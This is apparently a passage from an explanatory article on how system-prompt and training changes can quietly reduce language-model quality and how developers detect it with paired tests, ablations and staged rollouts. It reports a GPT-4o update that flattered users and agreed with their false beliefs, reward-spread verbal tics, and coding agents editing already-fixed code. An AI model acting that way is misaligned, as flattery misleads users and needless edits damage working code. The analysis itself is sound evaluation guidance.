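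OpenAI also did not publish whether, or by how much, the update reduced accuracy. The good results in mathematics and coding are similar to those of the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. Those models did about as well as before on most standard benchmarks but made more mistakes in conversation, especially when users stated a false belief. The GPT-4o update may have had the same effect. To find out, OpenAI would have to test the model from before and after the update on questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer.

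### How goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality

The flattery was obvious within a weekend, but OpenAI took months to trace a much smaller change in style. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those as well. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this especially alarming.

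Staff and users noticed even more of these creatures in GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI found that they were concentrated among people who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per reply was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt accounted for some of this, since it asked for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness. But mentions seemed to increase with each new model, which made OpenAI suspect its training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare how rewards during reinforcement learning scored replies with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". They compared replies to the same task, since playful tasks might otherwise have produced both more goblins and higher scores. In 76.2%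 of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with creatures higher.

Replies without the Nerdy prompt never received this reward, but mentions in them grew by nearly the same proportion, though not necessarily to a similar rate. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 30 per thousand replies with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it, both rates would have tripled.

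If the habit had spread from one group to the other, one would expect this parallel rise, but any other part of the training that favoured creature words could also have produced it. The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it. OpenAI reports no such comparison, so its evidence that the reward favoured goblins is stronger than its evidence that the reward caused all the goblins elsewhere.

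Mentions dropped when OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, but GPT-5.5, which never had the preset, used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning examples and found many with goblins and gremlins, which is some further evidence for its suspicion that reused replies spread the habit. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

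None of this shows that the model became less capable. OpenAI reports no fall in any evaluation, and contrasts the goblins with faults that do lower evaluation results. An explanation can use a goblin metaphor and still be correct. But a more harmful habit, such as guessing confidently, could spread in the same way if a reward happened to favour it.

Willison (2026) quotes a line that OpenAI added to the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5, banning mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI has also published a command that starts Codex without its goblin instructions. Users can compare the two versions to see whether the ban affects code quality as well as how often Codex mentions goblins.

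## How developers test for lost capability

Anthropic's tests missed the harm from the Claude Code word limits for weeks, until a broader set found it. A careful developer uses several checks, because each catches faults that the others miss. They write tests before writing the prompt, run the same tasks with the old and new versions, and remove lines from the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. They then repeat the tests for each model, release the change to a few users first, and watch live traffic.

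### Writing the tests before the prompt

In December 2024, Anthropic's Amanda Askell called test-driven development the "boring yet crucial secret behind good system prompts". She advises developers, in a passage Willison quotes, to start with messages where the model's default behaviour isn't what they want and find a prompt that corrects it. They then look for messages where the model misapplies the prompt, add more tests and repeat. For example, a company that wants short answers might start with ten questions that get rambling replies. Once the prompt works on those, the company would try requests that need a long answer, such as how to set up a router.

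Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not. To test web search in Claude, the team used questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample.

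This step catches prompts that don't work and prompts that the model applies too widely. It can easily miss damage to things the model already did well, because its tests come from cases where the default fails. Developers therefore also need regression tests, which are tasks the model passes nearly every time, so that any drop is easy to see.

Developers also need to test their scoring rules. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed several such faults and ran it in a less restrictive program. A terse assistant may round its numbers more often, and strict scoring would lower its score even though no user would notice a loss of capability.

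### Comparing two prompts on the same tasks

Once the tests exist, the developer can run them with the old and new prompts. In its training material, Anthropic recommends doing this automatically whenever someone changes an agent's instructions. In its example, an insurer shortens an agent's instructions and deletes a line against logging the contents of requests and responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards keep tagged personal data out of the logs. Four of the five checks on one task still pass, but the fifth fails because the logs now contain a customer's name and phone number from an untagged free-text field.

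One check can catch a fault like this if it happens every time. A fall of a few points takes far more tasks to detect. Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 70% of all possible tasks and the new one on 67%. A test has 80% power if it would detect this difference in 80% of attempts. Developers also have to limit false alarms, usually to 5% of the cases where the prompts are equally good. The number of tasks they need is

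N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The loss to detect is δ, here 0.03, and σ² is the variance of the difference in score on one task.

If each version runs its own random sample of tasks, the two variances add, so σ² = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.431, and N is about 3,750 tasks per version.

If both versions run the same tasks, neither gets an easier set, and only tasks whose result changes affect the measured difference. Suppose 10% of results flip, with 6.5% going from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The variance of the per-task difference is then 0.065 + 0.035 − 0.03² = 0.099, and N is about 860 tasks, so the developer needs about 1,720 runs in total instead of 7,500.

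*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a paired test of this kind, a version of McNemar's 1947 test, to check whether a compressed model has become less accurate. With 860 tasks, the example above would give about 56 losses and 30 gains. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these 86 flips would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Five losses and no gains would not be significant at the 5% level, since five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6% of the time.

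The benefit of pairing depends on how many results flip:

| Results that flip | Tasks needed to detect a fall from 70% to 67% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 20% | 1,730 |
| 25% | 2,170 |

A change of style could be near the bottom of this table. When Lee and colleagues asked models for a format such as JSON, about a quarter of the results flipped. Pairing also saves fewer tasks when comparing different models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut the required number of tasks by a factor of 2.15. It also found that three of the five methods it examined in standard sample-size calculators give about half the right number, 515 instead of 1,028 in its example, if the user takes the figure for independent samples and adjusts it for pairing in the obvious way.

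A starter set of 50 tasks is therefore far too small to detect a 3-point fall. The usual formulas for error bars are also unreliable at that size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that they usually greatly understate the uncertainty on small benchmarks, and advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions. Kübler and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

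### Running each task more than once

A model can change its verdict on an item even when the prompt stays the same. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 judged 18 flawed items twice with the same prompt. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but it changed its verdict on seven, dropping four rejections and adding three. On another set of 20 items, only one verdict changed.

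Flips can occur even if the model always chooses the most likely next token, because small rounding errors in the arithmetic can change which token that is. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B this way, 1.3% of results flipped when they repeated the same command, and 2.7% flipped on different hardware. A developer can run the old prompt twice to estimate how many flips to expect when nothing has changed.

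Averaging several attempts reduces this noise. In an example with 198 questions from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two models if each answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. More attempts do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, so at some point it is better to write new questions. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, found that in paired comparisons the noise from generating different answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

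Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against setting it to zero because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores noisier. Developers can also no longer always do this, since OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells them to leave the setting out of their requests.

Developers can also repeat each task to measure how reliable a model is. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on every task will succeed three times in a row in 86% of cases. If a new style lowers its success rate to 88%, its chance of three successes in a row falls to 68%. Anthropic recommends this stricter measure for products whose users expect the same quality every time.

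### What an average can hide

Suppose a company tests a new prompt on 900 support conversations, 90 of them with upset customers. Accuracy in those 90 falls from 80% to 60%, as 24 results go from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. In the other 810, gains exceed losses by 18, which raises accuracy by about 2 points. Overall accuracy stays the same, and a coin-toss test on all 900 would show no change, because total gains equal total losses.

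To find such a fault, developers have to check which tasks went from right to wrong. Researchers call each of these changes a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all tasks, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines it as a share of the tasks that the old model got right. In the example where the score fell from 70% to 67%, the rate is 6.5% by the first definition and 9.3% by the second.

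Sheng and Lu studied updates to open models that raised average accuracy but made some previously correct answers wrong. Qwen 3 was about 4 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 2.5 had correctly chosen the blue whale. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each of five updates failed between 10 and 17 problems that the earlier model had solved.

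Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers an update would break, using the KL divergence between the old and new versions of the model and several other measures. The new model's confidence predicted this best on multiple-choice questions. KL and related measures helped most often on harder mathematics and code, but no measure worked everywhere. Developers therefore have to score the answers even if they know how far a change has moved the model's output. Sheng and Lu leave system prompt changes to future work.

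Kübler and colleagues test for damage confined to one group of tasks. For each group, they divide losses minus gains by the square root of all flips, which gives 18/√30, or 3.3, for the upset customers. They then take the largest value and simulate how often coin tosses would produce one as large. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy over six benchmarks had fallen by only 0.11 points. A test on all the results together gave a 21% probability of such a fall by chance alone, whereas the test on the worst benchmark gave 1.4%.

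These methods help only if the tests include the situations where the model fails. Standard benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained questions, without upset users or long conversations. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer scored about as well on most of these benchmarks as they had before that training.

Coding benchmarks have similar gaps. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents bug reports about code that someone had already fixed. Even the best models edited the working code in at least a third of cases. Changing the agents' instructions strongly affected how often they made this error. But in the two models tested with four different prompts, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, stayed within the margin of error. A developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen no difference between the prompts. Prompts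 that discouraged needless edits could also make agents leave broken code alone.

Testers may also use a different version of the product than customers do. Many Anthropic employees ran a version of Claude Code for trying out new features, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists this among the reasons the company missed the faults. In April 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

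### Removing one line at a time

If the new prompt scores worse, ablation (removing parts of the prompt and retesting) can help developers find the line responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that everything else must stay the same between tests, even the token budget and the scoring.

Deleting one line of a system prompt may change little if another line has the same effect, as with the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts, so developers can also remove related lines as a group. Ablation only removes lines, so it can't reveal that the prompt lacks an instruction it needs.

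Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which may itself affect the results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested this with records of earlier work that coding agents had retrieved from memory. The researchers suspected that instructions in these records were misleading the agents. When they removed the suspect lines, agents succeeded in an average of 0.60 more of their four attempts at each task. When they removed the same number of other lines at random, the gain was 0.48. They concluded that the amount of text caused the harm, not the instructions. System prompts may behave differently, but developers can easily add the same control by removing an unrelated line of similar length or replacing the suspect line with neutral text.

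Testing many lines produces false alarms. If a prompt has 40 lines and none of them has any effect, testing each at the 5% level will produce two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the tests are independent.

The Holm correction reduces this chance to at most 5%. It sorts the results by p-value, the probability of their arising by chance. With 40 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applies the correction to 40 comparisons, 28 of which the researchers had planned in writing before collecting the main data.

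The correction makes real losses harder to detect. In the example with 10% flips, a developer would need about 1,820 tasks instead of 860 to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the strictest threshold. With 40 ablations, that is over 70,000 runs. A developer can use fewer runs by testing every line on a small set of tasks, then retesting only the most suspicious lines on new tasks.

Anthropic did not report whether it made such a correction when it found the 3% drop. It has since promised to continue its ablations and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Shihipar said in the July interview with Willison that the prompt has a designated owner, who must approve any change.

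### Repeating the tests for each model

A prompt that works well for one model may make a newer model's answers worse. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models. An instruction that brought a wordy model's answers down to a reasonable length might make this one leave out something important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns that habits from older prompts could make the newer model's answers "overly mechanical".

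The Claude Code team runs all its evaluations on each new model before switching to it. This catches instructions that have become unnecessary or harmful, but it can't find faults in behaviour the evaluations don't cover. Staff also need to make sure that each change reaches only the intended model. After the word limits also reached two older models, Anthropic added guidance on this to the instructions file for Claude Code's own source code.

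### Releasing to a few users and watching live traffic

Releasing a change to a small group first exposes it to requests that nobody thought to test. Anthropic gives new Claude Code features to its own employees first, then to everyone if enough employees keep using them. For any prompt change that might make the model less intelligent, Anthropic now promises a waiting period, broader evaluations and a gradual release.

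Employees are unusual users, though, and a waiting period only helps if someone measures the right thing. Comparing two groups of customers is more realistic but less sensitive, because the groups send different requests. The developer can't pair the results and so needs sample sizes like the 3,750 in the earlier example. The measure must also reflect quality, which user ratings did not do in OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

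After the full release, complaints and usage data can reveal faults that appear only in long sessions or rare states, such as the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. But Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints of March 2026 from ordinary variation in feedback. Users also can't report errors they don't notice. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who said that in automated work, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

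Reading a random sample of replies helps, but small samples reveal little about rare errors. If reviewers find no mistakes in 100 replies, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Developers can also track behaviour that they can measure without knowing the correct answer. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching the code first towards editing it first. Such a shift doesn't prove that the code got worse, but staff can use it to decide what to check. A developer with access to the model's activations could also track its position on the Assistant Axis.

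### What developers publish

Developers' public guides include very little about how scores change with the system prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide has ready-made prompts for writing style, persistence and coding, but no scores with or without them. OpenAI gave only rough ranges for the effect of leaner GPT-5.6 prompts, and Anthropic gave no scores for its shorter Claude Code prompt.

In its 2024 post *A statistical approach to model evaluations*, Anthropic advises anyone comparing models to publish the average difference, its standard error, a confidence interval and the correlation between the models' scores. Miller's paper, which the post summarises, also covers comparisons of prompts. But Anthropic published only the difference for the 3% drop in Claude Code.

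Outsiders can seldom test for lost capability themselves, because they don't have the system prompts. Willison (2026) noted in April, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Published benchmark scores can also go out of date when a prompt changes. One commenter quoted by InfoQ called it deceptive to publish benchmarks and then change the prompt they used, and asked companies to at least tell users.

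### A test plan for a terse, informal assistant

Suppose a broadband company wants its support assistant to be brief and casual. Staff first write 40 style tests. The assistant should use this style in half of them but not in the other half, such as when a customer needs ten steps to repair a connection or wants to close a dead parent's account.

They then collect 900 past conversations whose answers they can check against account records. About 600 contain ordinary questions. In 150, the customer states something false, such as that a contract has ended and there is no exit fee. The last 150 are long or angry. Staff score whether each reply is correct and, separately, whether it contains everything the customer needs. Before running the tests, the developers decide to accept a loss of at most 3 points in correct replies.

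Developers test five prompts: the old one, a terse one, an informal one, one that is both terse and informal, and the old one with neutral text added to match the length of the new instructions. They base the release decision on the comparison between the old prompt and the combined one, and use the others to help explain any loss. They also run the old prompt twice to see how many results change between identical runs.

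In a made-up set of results, the combined prompt loses 70 correct replies and gains 40, a net loss of 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.6), so the company doesn't release it. The terse prompt loses nearly as much and the informal one almost nothing. Staff read the 70 lost replies and find that the assistant often stopped before working out a refund. They replace the strict word limit with an instruction to be brief once the answer is complete.

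The revised prompt must be tested on 900 new conversations, because staff chose the revision after seeing the first set. This time it loses 48 and gains 44, a net loss of 0.4 points, with an interval from a gain of 1.6 to a loss of 2.5. The whole interval is within the 3-point limit, so the company can go ahead if there is no separate loss in long conversations or in those with angry or mistaken customers.

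Employees use the exact version planned for release for a week, then 5% of customers get it. The company compares the share of customers on the old and new versions who return with the same problem within seven days. If the old version's rate is 10%, reliably detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,800 customers per group. Staff turn each confirmed failure into a new test and rerun all the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.
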